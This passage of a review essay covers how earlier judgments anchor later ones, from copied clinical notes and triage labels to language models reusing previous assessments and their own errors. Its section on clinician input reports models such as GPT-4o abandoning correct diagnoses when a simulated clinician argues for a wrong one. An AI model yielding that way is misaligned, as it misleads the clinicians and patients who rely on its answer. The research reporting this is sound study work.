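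*Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) describes a 77-year-old woman with ovarian cancer who had once had a pulmonary embolism. The admitting intern wrote that she would receive heparin to prevent blood clots but never ordered it. A different team took over the next day, and its intern copied the plan into a new note. The same text then appeared on four consecutive days with two senior colleagues' signatures. Two days after going home, she had another pulmonary embolism. The decision to give heparin was sound, but each reader could take the written plan to mean she was getting it, although the medication record would have shown that she wasn't.

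In one case from the Joint Commission's notice, an emergency department told a man with a newly found heart rhythm disorder and possible heart disease to see his own doctor for a stress test. Over the next two years, that doctor copied the same assessment and plan into the notes of 12 visits and failed to diagnose the heart disease. The man died of a heart attack, and the doctor was liable for his death.

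### A triage label and a missed test

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) provides the best evidence of how much an early label usually changes what doctors do. Case reports can't show this because they begin with a failure. The study covered 108,019 visits to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2018, all by patients already diagnosed with heart failure who came in short of breath. Heart failure could explain the symptom, but so could a pulmonary embolism, which needs different treatment.

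Before a doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit. In 4.1% of cases this note mentioned heart failure, for example "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure) instead of just "SOB". The researchers compared patients with and without this mention, adjusting for age, vital signs, severity of heart failure and several risk factors for embolism. They also adjusted for which doctor was on duty, so in effect they compared patients of the same doctor.

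| | Heart failure mentioned | Heart failure not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time until that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Doctor ordered a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors tested about a third fewer patients for embolism when the nurse had mentioned heart failure. Yet within 30 days, about as many of these patients as of the others were found to have one. If those embolisms were already there at the first visit, as Ly and colleagues assume, the mention of heart failure was no guide to the risk of embolism, but doctors still tested for it less and found it later.

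This comes close to proving excessive deference, because the study compares the label's influence with the information it carried. The 30-day result leaves some doubt, because its margin of error allows for a risk up to 0.23 percentage points lower in the labeled group, a relative drop of about a fifth. Even that would be smaller than the drop in testing.

The evidence for delayed diagnosis is weaker than the evidence for reduced testing because it rests on a few patients rather than hundreds. About 4,400 visits had the label, and before adjustment only 0.05% of them, or about two, led to a diagnosis of embolism in the emergency department. At the other group's rate, there would have been ten or eleven.

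The cause may also be something other than the nurse's words. A patient who tells the nurse "my heart failure is back" will probably tell the doctor the same, so the doctor may be reacting to the patient. Ly and colleagues can't rule this out. In that case, an early conclusion would still have influenced the doctor, but it would have been the patient's. Nurses may also have noticed signs, such as swollen legs, that the data didn't include.

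The study also doesn't show that fewer tests left patients worse off. Most tests for embolism find nothing, and some expose the patient to radiation. Of the patients without the label, doctors tested 13.4% and diagnosed an embolism on the spot in 0.23%, about one for every 58 tested. The researchers don't know whether the delays led to any other harm.

One suggestion is to give doctors the patient's signs and symptoms instead of a diagnosis. In this setting, doctors would lose little information, because heart failure was already in the patient's record. They would lose more if the first clinician had seen something that the next one couldn't. The same trade-off arises when a language model reads the triage note, or when a hospital hides the first diagnosis from a second reader.

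### Bans, templates and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to stop clinicians from copying. In July 2016 a large hospital in Taipei set its record system to reject any progress note that was more than 70% similar to earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues compared the six months before the change with the two and a half years after it. The average level of copying fell from 35.7% to 23.7%, and the share of patients who returned within 14 days with the same disease fell from 3.46% to 1.5%. Death rates and length of stay hardly changed.

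Readmissions fell sharply, but most of the drop came after most of the decline in copying. In the first 11 months, copying fell by 9 percentage points and readmissions fell from 3.46% to 2.68%. In the next four months, copying fell by less than 4 more points, but readmissions fell to 0.86%. The hospital was also extending its electronic records in 2017, and the study had no comparison hospital, so something other than the ban may explain much of the improvement.

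A similarity limit can also miss a wrong diagnosis, because a doctor can keep the word "pneumonia", rewrite everything around it and still pass the check. Bans are unpopular too, and Hirschtick notes that determined users can easily get around them.

Kahn and colleagues tried a gentler approach at four American teaching hospitals. They gave new doctors a lecture and an optional note template that imported less text automatically. Doctors using it picked out the relevant laboratory results themselves, whereas an older template might paste in every result. Reviewers compared 200 notes from before the change with 199 from after. The later notes were about a quarter shorter, and doctors signed them more than an hour earlier in the day. This casts some doubt on how much time copying saves, and Grattan and colleagues cite outpatient research in which copying did not help doctors finish their notes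 sooner.

The reviewers also rated the later notes as more accurate (4.1 on a five-point scale, up from 3.8). However, they knew which notes were the later ones, and they often disagreed with one another. The new doctors also had several more months of experience by then, which could explain part of the gain. The share of notes copied from another doctor fell from 14% to 5%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

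A third approach lets clinicians copy but shows readers where the text came from. *Safe practices for copy and paste in the EHR* (Tsou, 2017) sets out four recommendations from an American patient-safety partnership: make copied text easy to recognize, keep its provenance available, train staff, and monitor how they copy. A reader of the three pneumonia notes could then see at once that two of them repeated the first. Epic, a widely used record system, can already trace the source of every character, but Dean knew of very few organizations that used this systematically to improve their notes. According to Grattan and colleagues, Epic may also credit copied text to someone who had copied it earlier instead of the original author.

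Knowing the source still doesn't tell a reader whether anyone checked the text. Hirschtick suggests that a doctor who copies a medical history should go over it with the patient and add a dated statement that it is accurate. If the statement is true, the copy becomes a second piece of evidence. But the next doctor can copy the statement too, so a reader should check that its date matches the note's. Hersh would let doctors freely copy verified facts that don't change, such as a past operation, but not recent findings that probably will, such as those from a physical examination.

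Structured handoffs give the outgoing clinician a fixed list of points to cover. I-PASS, a widely taught protocol, covers the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, a list of actions, and plans for what might go wrong. The incoming clinician then repeats the main points back. An action list might have exposed the missing heparin order, because it separates what still has to be done from what is already done. In a 2014 *New England Journal of Medicine* before-and-after study of nine hospitals, medical errors fell by 23% after pediatric residents adopted I-PASS along with training. Repeating the main points back catches misunderstandings, but it doesn't test whether the diagnosis is correct.

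In a diagnostic time-out, the team pauses at a set point to review the evidence and ask what else could explain it and which findings don't fit the diagnosis. This is a form of re-derivation, so it is most worthwhile when the working diagnosis has a good chance of being wrong. The move from the emergency department to a ward is one such point, given how often doctors at the German hospital later revised a diagnosis of pneumonia.

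## What does a clinical language model do with an earlier assessment?

A language model that assesses the same patient several times can work from the latest measurements alone or also read its previous assessment. Zeng and Zhang compared the two approaches on real intensive-care records and found that including the previous assessment made the next one worse more often than better.

### The same patients with and without a previous assessment

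The data came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymized hospital records. Zeng and Zhang chose 1,000 patients who needed invasive ventilation (a breathing machine connected through the airway) between 12 and 72 hours after entering intensive care. They matched each one with a patient who did not need it but was of the same sex, similar in age and in the same type of unit. They took 6,580 snapshots of the patients' conditions at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours, leaving out any after ventilation had begun.

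At each snapshot, a model read a summary of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results from the past 24 hours and estimated the risk that the patient would need ventilation in the next 24 hours. It did this once with the measurements alone and once with its own previous assessment added. That assessment contained a risk estimate and the findings for and against deterioration, and the model was instructed to keep or revise it. A patient's first snapshot has no previous assessment, so the comparison covers only the other 4,580 snapshots.

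The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Its error on a snapshot was the difference between its estimate and the outcome, which counted as 100% if the patient needed ventilation within 24 hours and 0% if not. The previous assessment increased this error in 46% of cases, reduced it in 30% and left it unchanged in the rest. On average, the error grew by 3.6 percentage points. Zeng and Zhang then repeated the test with a second group of 2,000 patients, asking for the risk that a patient would need vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. This time the error grew in 47% of cases and shrank in 29%.

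They also ran the ventilation test on seven other models, some of them trained for medicine. The average error rose by 0.4 to 3.6 points in all eight models, and Qwen3-8B was the worst affected. Of the estimates whose accuracy changed, 53% to 60% got worse. Larger models did better in the Qwen and Mistral families but slightly worse in MedGemma, Google's medical family.

### A weak forecaster and an upward drift

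The extra error may come from a general rise in the estimates rather than from models holding on to wrong assessments. Reading the previous assessment raised Qwen3-8B's estimates by 9.5 points on average, and more than four fifths of all the movement was upward. Half the snapshots came from patients who never needed ventilation, and some of the others came more than a day before it began. Because most snapshots were not followed by ventilation within a day, a general rise in the estimates increases the average error. If 31% of the snapshots preceded ventilation within a day, a uniform rise of 9.5 points would add 9.5 × (0.69 − 0.31) = 3.6 points to the error, which is the whole increase Zeng and Zhang found. The same rise would have reduced the error in a group where most patients soon needed ventilation.

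Qwen3-8B also forecast very poorly. Given one snapshot taken within a day before ventilation and one that was not, it rated the first as riskier only about 54% of the time (an AUROC of 0.54), whether or not it was shown the previous assessment. Guessing would give 50%, so its earlier estimates were hardly evidence at all.

They also had little to add because every snapshot fell within the patient's first day in intensive care, so the 24-hour summary already covered the measurements behind the previous assessment. An ideal reader would have given that assessment almost no weight. An earlier judgment from a better forecaster, or from someone who had examined the patient, might have improved the next estimate.

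All eight models were small by current standards, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The main model also answered without first writing out its reasoning. The size of the effect may be quite different in the flagship models of 2026.

### Changing one thing at a time

In ordinary records, the patient's condition and the previous assessment change together. Zeng and Zhang separated them with two controlled experiments on Qwen3-8B.

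In one experiment, the researchers kept the patient's data the same, replaced the previous risk estimate with an invented one of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and left the rest of the previous assessment blank. Raising the invented estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points, about a third of that 80-point increase. For vasopressors, the new estimate rose by 24 points.

Zeng and Zhang also report that the average error was 59 points when the invented estimate pointed away from the outcome and 33 when it pointed towards it. This is the same 26-point shift measured differently, because a higher estimate reduces the error for patients who need ventilation and increases it for those who don't. The experiment is equally strong evidence that a correct earlier estimate reduces error and that a wrong one increases it.

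This influence alone does not prove that Qwen3-8B deferred too much, since it could not detect that the number was invented. But the prompt presented the number as the model's own earlier estimate, and its real estimates were nearly useless, so moving a third of the way toward the number was far too much. The model was given no information about its track record, however, so any application that supplies such an estimate is partly responsible for the mistake.

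The other experiment kept the previous assessment fixed and replaced the new breathing measurements with invented ones. The strongest version changed the breathing rate by 14 breaths a minute, blood oxygen saturation by 7 percentage points and the flow of extra oxygen by 4 liters a minute.

| Strength of the new evidence | Change in estimated risk if the patient worsened | Change if the patient improved |
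|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16 points | −12 points |
| Moderate | +31 points | −19 points |
| Strong | +45 points | −26 points |

The model revised its estimates in the right direction, and by more when the evidence was stronger, but it responded more to bad news than to good. Part of this gap exists because an estimate of 20% has more room to rise than to fall. After Zeng and Zhang corrected for this, the gap reversed slightly for subtle evidence but remained for moderate and strong evidence. They suggest that such a model may be slow to lower a high estimate when a patient recovers.

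However, equal changes in a measurement are not always equally strong evidence. If a patient's oxygen saturation is 95%, a fall of 7 points to 88% is alarming, but a rise can be at most 5 points and would mean little. Zeng and Zhang kept their invented values within physiological limits, so some of the improvements must have been smaller than the matching deteriorations. The model may therefore be partly right to respond more strongly to deteriorations.

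The best-supported result is that a number given without evidence can move a small model's estimate by about a quarter of the scale, even when the patient's data stay the same. This held for two medical outcomes. Average error rose in eight models, but the rise may depend on the mix of patients and on how badly the models forecast.

### Warnings and an evidence check

Zeng and Zhang tried two changes to Qwen3-8B's instructions. In one, they told the model to form its own estimate from the current data before looking at the previous assessment. In the other, they warned it that the previous assessment might be inaccurate, outdated or overconfident. Each change reduced the pull towards the earlier estimate by only about 1.4 points. The first left the average error practically unchanged. The warning increased it slightly, and the share of snapshots harmed by the previous assessment rose by 4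 percentage points.

The instruction to form an estimate first was hard to follow because the previous assessment was already in the context and the output format had no place for a preliminary estimate. A stricter version would call the model twice and show it the previous assessment only in the second call.

Their other remedy, Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update, uses two separate estimates, one made with the previous assessment and one without. A program then compares up to seven breathing and blood-gas measurements with their values at the previous snapshot, adding a point for each that has clearly worsened and subtracting a point for each that has clearly improved. It accepts the estimate made with the previous assessment only if the total reaches a threshold and is in the same direction as the difference between the two estimates. Otherwise it uses the other estimate.

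Suppose the model estimates a risk of 40% from the data alone and 55% after reading its previous assessment. If the patient's saturation has fallen by 4 points and the oxygen flow has risen by 2 liters a minute, with everything else steady, the total is +2. This meets the threshold of 2, so the program uses the 55% estimate. If only the saturation has changed, it uses the 40% estimate.

Without the rule, 60% of the changes in accuracy were for the worse. A threshold of 2 reduced this to 47%, and a threshold of 3 to 42%. At those thresholds, however, the program used the previous assessment in only 5.6% and 1.7% of cases, respectively. Accepting the same number of changes at random would have left the harmful share at 60%, so the rule selected better changes than chance would have.

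Even so, the rule was no more accurate on average than never showing the model its previous assessment, which needs one call instead of two. The rule would be more useful where earlier assessments contain information that the current data lack. But it checks only whether the patient has changed in the same direction, so it would reject a correct earlier diagnosis in a patient whose measurements were stable.

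### Repeated notes and planted diagnoses

Doctors' copied notes raise the separate problem of double counting. Zeng and Zhang found little sign of this with measurements. When the new evidence only restated the old values, 97% of Qwen3-8B's estimates did not change.

*Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes* (Koo, 2025) found a similar result with whole notes. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini read the hospital notes of 8,000 patients and listed ten kinds of diagnosis each patient might have at the next visit. Koo then inserted verbatim copies of earlier notes into later ones. The share of actual diagnoses that appeared in the lists went from 47.9% to 48.0% for Gemini and from 36.3% to 36.1% for GPT-4o mini.

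This test may not have been sensitive enough to detect double counting, since deleting laboratory values and scrambling characters also made almost no difference. The copied notes were also genuine, and repeating a true diagnosis does little harm to a list of ten, but a copied error could matter more.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, compared the effects of adding copied text and adding summaries written by another AI model to patient records. They had a model use the records of 300 hospital patients to write the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. Adding copied notes hardly changed the quality of that section, while adding AI-written summaries of the same length lowered it slightly. When the AI-written summaries made up half the record, the rated accuracy was about half a point lower on a five-point scale than with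 copied snippets. Rewording the copied notes with AI had no such effect, so the problem was the content of the summaries rather than their style.

The same researchers then planted a diagnosis in a note as an unconfirmed possibility, choosing one that appeared nowhere else in the patient's record. The planted text caused the main model to include the diagnosis in 24.6% of new summaries when the condition often accompanies the patient's main disease, and in 16.1% when it was unrelated. The rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the change.

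The models stated the planted diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases, so there was little sign of diagnostic momentum. But Liu and colleagues tested only one step, and momentum builds over several. Summaries are also meant to mention recorded possibilities. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the cases judged only 14 of the planted diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of those 14 reappeared, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

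A written report can also contradict an image given to the model. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether chest X-rays were normal, using the image and accompanying clinical text. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time. When the researchers replaced the text with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%. When they replaced the image instead, its accuracy was 82%.

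It was reasonable for GPT-5 to follow the text, because it was right 83% of the time from the text alone and only 67% from the image alone. If the two sources err independently, the odds that the text is right when they disagree are (0.83/0.17) ÷ (0.67/0.33), or about 2.4 to 1. Given only these two rates, a model should follow the text. The fall to 18% doesn't show that GPT-5 deferred too much, because the substituted text was always wrong. Its score from the image alone does show that it read X-rays poorly. Adding up to five irrelevant earlier reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 86% to 84%, while the accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79% to 66%.

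### Models shown a clinician's opinion

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest benefit from an earlier judgment. The researchers gave 21 versions of eight models 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked for possible diagnoses and next steps. In some runs, the prompt also included an expert clinician's list, which contained the correct diagnosis. In others, it included the list of a clinician who had missed that diagnosis. Either way, the prompt told the model to do its own analysis.

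The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and every model improved. The misleading list lowered the share by 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 models. GPT-4o's share fell by almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell.

Some of the gain was copying, since a model that repeated the expert's whole list would always include the right answer. Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning. But all 21 models also put the correct diagnosis first more often, which copying the list in arbitrary order would not guarantee. The two averages don't show whether deference helps in practice, because that depends on how often real clinicians resemble the expert.

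The misleading clinician also recommended harmful next steps. The researchers ran each case 20 times. On average, models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal recommendations in at least one run, but only 5% in more than half of the runs. Keeping only the steps that appear in most runs would therefore remove most of the dangerous ones, but it would also lose some good advice, since this filter kept 73% of the expert's helpful steps.

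In another test, a simulated clinician argued with a model after it had chosen a diagnosis. The clinician argued for the right answer if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong answer if the model was right. The model's switches correspond to rescues and overrides, although its first answer was still in the conversation.

| Model | Wrong at first, switched to the right diagnosis | Right at first, switched to the wrong diagnosis |
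|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o changed its answer in response to almost any argument. Extended reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to change its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. It prevented about 40 switches to a wrong answer for every 100 arguments against a right one, but it also prevented about 60 corrections for every 100 arguments against a wrong one. At these rates, the reasoning version does better only if clinicians argue against right answers at least one and a half times as often as they correct wrong ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to the reasoning version, because it made fewer mistakes initially and those may have been harder to correct.

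Omitting the reasons for a conclusion can increase or decrease its influence, depending on the model. GPT-5 without extended reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 46% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one and in 17% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 43% of cases with reasons and 74% without.

Unlike Zeng and Zhang, Lopez and colleagues found a prompt that helped. When the clinician's message began by admitting uncertainty ("I am not confident in my reasoning"), GPT-5 without extended reasoning regained the 10 points it had lost with the misleading list and kept its gain from the expert's list. The models were more capable than Qwen3-8B, but the task was also easier, because a list of possible diagnoses can include both the clinician's ideas and the model's own, whereas a single risk estimate has to fall somewhere between them.

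A clinician may steer a model without stating an opinion. In interviews described in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, several clinicians said their follow-up questions could lead AMIE, a diagnostic model, to conclusions the evidence did not support.

### Holding to a working diagnosis

A working diagnosis should become more accurate as test results arrive. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 models and 20 invented blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first clinic visit to full pathology and genetic results. The models had to request each piece of information and give a diagnosis in every round.

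Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (66%) were still not fully right in the last round. Of 307 that were right at first, 156 (51%) were no longer fully right in the last round. The researchers describe this as anchoring. Models varied greatly in how often they corrected early mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its mistakes, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

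Much of the apparent deterioration came from stricter grading. The third and last round required the exact subtype of the cancer, so a diagnosis that was specific enough in the first round could earn only partial credit. In one case, models correctly diagnosed a bone marrow disorder and later correctly changed this to acute leukemia, but lost credit because they did not give the full genetic classification.

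The models also often failed to ask for new results, such as pathology reports, that could have led them to revise their diagnoses. They obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, and some requested just one or two items before answering. This resembles the behavior of the emergency doctors who ordered fewer tests for embolism when a triage note mentioned heart failure. But Braitsch and colleagues did not run the last round without the earlier diagnoses in the context, so the working diagnosis may not be why the models requested less information.

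Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, gave nine models the findings of 1,050 cases one at a time, so the models did not have to search for them. After each finding, a model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses, and it could not take a commitment back. The researchers marked the point where the findings ruled out all but one diagnosis, then shuffled the findings before it. This changed the final outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Yet models that had not committed by the marked point gave the ten diagnoses nearly the same probabilities in either order. The order seems to have mainly affected when models committed.

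Invented findings had a more lasting effect. Feng and colleagues inserted one into each of 318 cases, where it supported a wrong diagnosis either strongly or weakly. When it came early, some models were up to 27 percentage points less accurate with the strong version than with the weak one. They still favored the wrong diagnosis more with the strong version after seeing all the genuine findings. Because the inserted text was a finding rather than another person's verdict, the models had some reason to keep taking it into account, but the genuine findings should by then have settled the question.

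A correct early hypothesis can also lead a model to miss a second disease. In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 interviewed simulated patients who had two diseases at once. The researchers ran the same patients twice, opening once with the symptoms of each disease. GPT-5.6 anchored on whichever disease the opening suggested and kept asking about it. It found the other mainly when a symptom already in view pointed to it. Poor questioning was only part of the problem, because in the main test GPT-5.6 named exactly the right pair for 6% of two-disease patients after an interview and for only 10% when it had the complete record from the start.

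## Why do a model's own errors make further errors more likely?

When an agent works alone for hundreds of steps, most of the conclusions it inherits are its own. A wrong reply can spoil the final result directly and also make the agent less accurate at later steps.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is then p^t. To find the length of task it can complete with probability s, set p^t equal to s and take logarithms:

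t = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, its chance of completing the task without an error falls to one half after 69 steps. If p = 0.999, that takes 693 steps. A test of single steps would barely distinguish these two models, but the second can handle tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

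The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed agent runs, including one critical error in each run. Of the other 331 errors, the agents later repaired 205 (62%), and another 22 did no harm.

The formula also assumes that p stays constant, which is often too optimistic. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., 2026) therefore treats it as a baseline and not as a description of real agents. If a coding agent completes each of four separate repairs 80% of the time, it should complete all four 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, compounding can't be the whole explanation. The later repairs may have been harder in themselves, or the agent's earlier work may have made them harder. To tell these apart, researchers have to keep the step the same and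 change only the history.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave the model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they gave it one word, and the model had to look up the word's number, add it to the running total and report the new total. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

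The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total. A model that wrongly answered 58 at the second turn would still get credit for −6 at the third. One mistake therefore did not count against every later turn, and if p were constant, the scores would have formed a flat line.

Instead, accuracy fell as the task went on. With thinking turned off, nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers reliably for far longer, so the difficulty was in combining these operations while keeping track of a total.

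There were two possible causes. The context grows with every turn, and models often do worse with longer contexts, whatever they contain. The context also accumulates the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them contained errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 100 even when the history contained no errors, and that drop had to come from the length of the context. Histories with planted errors were just as long, so any further drop had to come from the errors. The more errors the researchers planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. A model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

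Larger models could handle a long history. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history had no errors, but they still got worse when it contained some.

### Which remedies worked

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out their reasoning before each answer, did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

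Removing old turns also helped. When the researchers showed a non-thinking model only its most recent turns, it lasted longer the fewer turns it saw. This method suits a running sum because the model needs only the latest total. It would fail in a task where turn 90 depends on something from turn 3.

Asking the model to check its earlier total before continuing, and to recompute it if necessary, gave mixed results. Gemma 3 models improved in the early turns, but the added text made them run out of context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Taking a majority vote over several answers at each turn helped only slightly.

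### Why a model might continue its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the way developers train language models, which is largely to predict the next token from the text before it. After a long list of sums with many mistakes, the most likely continuation is another sum that may be wrong.

The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains examples. Given three English words with their French translations and a fourth word without one, a model will supply the missing translation. This is called in-context learning. A model's own earlier answers look much like such examples, so it may copy their error rate along with their format. Larger models are better at learning patterns from context, which would explain why using larger models did not solve the problem. But the running-sum experiment measured only answers, so it can't confirm this explanation.

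*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models that had just made a failed tool call and had the failure in their context. Before the failure, the failed call was never the single most likely next action, but afterwards it was in a large fraction of cases. Copying also made the correct call more likely, since the two calls usually differed by only one argument, but the failed call's probability rose more.

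Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied the internal computations of 22 open models with thinking disabled. Armstrong set a model's first answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" to yes or no, then asked a different question about chess. The two versions of the conversation differed by a single token, so that token must have caused any difference in the second answer. In every model, this effect depended mostly on one pattern in the numbers the model computes internally. Removing that pattern left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random pattern left most of it.

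This shows one way a model's answer can affect its later ones. But consistency between related answers isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who thinks chess is a sport has some reason to answer other questions about chess differently from someone who doesn't.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for why thinking helps. Developers train thinking models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. This may weaken the models' tendency to follow earlier errors with more errors. The other possible explanation is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn separately. The researchers found no references to earlier answers in the models' reasoning.

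The researchers also asked ordinary models to reason step by step, and this did not remove self-conditioning. The result doesn't support one explanation over the other, because these models had not had the same training and their earlier reasoning stayed in the context. The reasoning had to stay there because the models stopped reasoning without it.

A later experiment complicates the second explanation. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns any text into a 32-character code. The computation took 196 tool calls, and the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call without a mistake. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right (62%), which corresponds to about 99.8% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs, including some abandoned development runs, never produced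 a code.

When the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning, the model succeeded far less often, and moving the same reasoning into its visible replies did not restore its performance. Deleting old reasoning can therefore remove something the model relies on, so it is not a general safeguard. Pai and Xian didn't plant errors, though, so their experiment doesn't show whether gpt-oss-120b would have self-conditioned if its reasoning had been kept.

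Thinking doesn't protect a model from the effects of earlier errors in every task. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that reasoning models can be less accurate when their context contains a failed attempt at the same problem.

### Snowballing answers and lost conversations

Researchers had seen a similar effect within a single reply. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether a number is prime. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then gave a justification. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave the factorization 13 × 745, which actually equals 9,685.

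The researchers then asked the same model about its false claims in a new session. GPT-4, for example, correctly answered that 9,677 is not divisible by 13. Overall, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognized 87%. Apparently, the models had made claims they could have rejected because those claims fit an answer they had already given. These percentages may be somewhat too high, since the correct answer to questions like the one about 9,677 is "no", and a model inclined to say "no" would score well.

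Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced the number of wrong answers, but it didn't end the snowballing. In about 95% of the cases that GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could identify as false when given the claim separately.

An early answer can also cause errors throughout a conversation. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece at a time. In one problem, a boy can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers "three hours" at this point is wrong, because the user's next message adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the right answer five hours.

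Across 15 models, scores fell by an average of 39% when tasks were split across several messages instead of given all at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the tasks had lost little information.

In the coding and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This doesn't prove that answering early lowered the scores, because the tasks on which models answered early may have differed from those on which they waited.

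In another, more convincing experiment, the user repeated every piece of the task in one message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, up from 59.1 without the reminder, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces with no conversation before them. The earlier conversation therefore lowered its score by about 14 points, even though the final message contained all the information.

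Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that deleting a model's own replies partly restored its accuracy on mathematics problems presented in pieces. With those replies in place, some models had invented a detail early on and kept using it, and others had carried forward a faulty argument that the problem was impossible.

The researchers also looked at real conversations. In 104 of 729 replies (14%), GPT-5.2 wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply, such as a setting from a piece of code that the user had asked it to replace. They took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The problem disappeared in all 96. This rules out length as the cause, but the result is otherwise unsurprising, because a model can't carry over something that has been removed.

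The earlier replies were sometimes necessary too. About 36% of users' messages could be answered without the earlier conversation, but deleting all of it made answers much worse overall. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as or better than keeping the full text.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to a misunderstanding between user and model, not a lack of ability. The two accounts are compatible, because a model may first answer wrongly for lack of information and then rely on that answer, which would explain why supplying the information later doesn't fully correct the error.

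The reasoning models that Laban and Hayashi tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got lost about as badly as the other models. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Even if software deletes a model's private reasoning, the assumptions in its visible replies stay in its context.

A model that can usually solve a problem can still fail when its context contains an earlier wrong answer to it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often models solved each problem with and without a wrong earlier reply in the context. The two success rates were only weakly correlated for GPT-4.1 (0.13), but much more strongly for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73).

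### Longer and more realistic tasks

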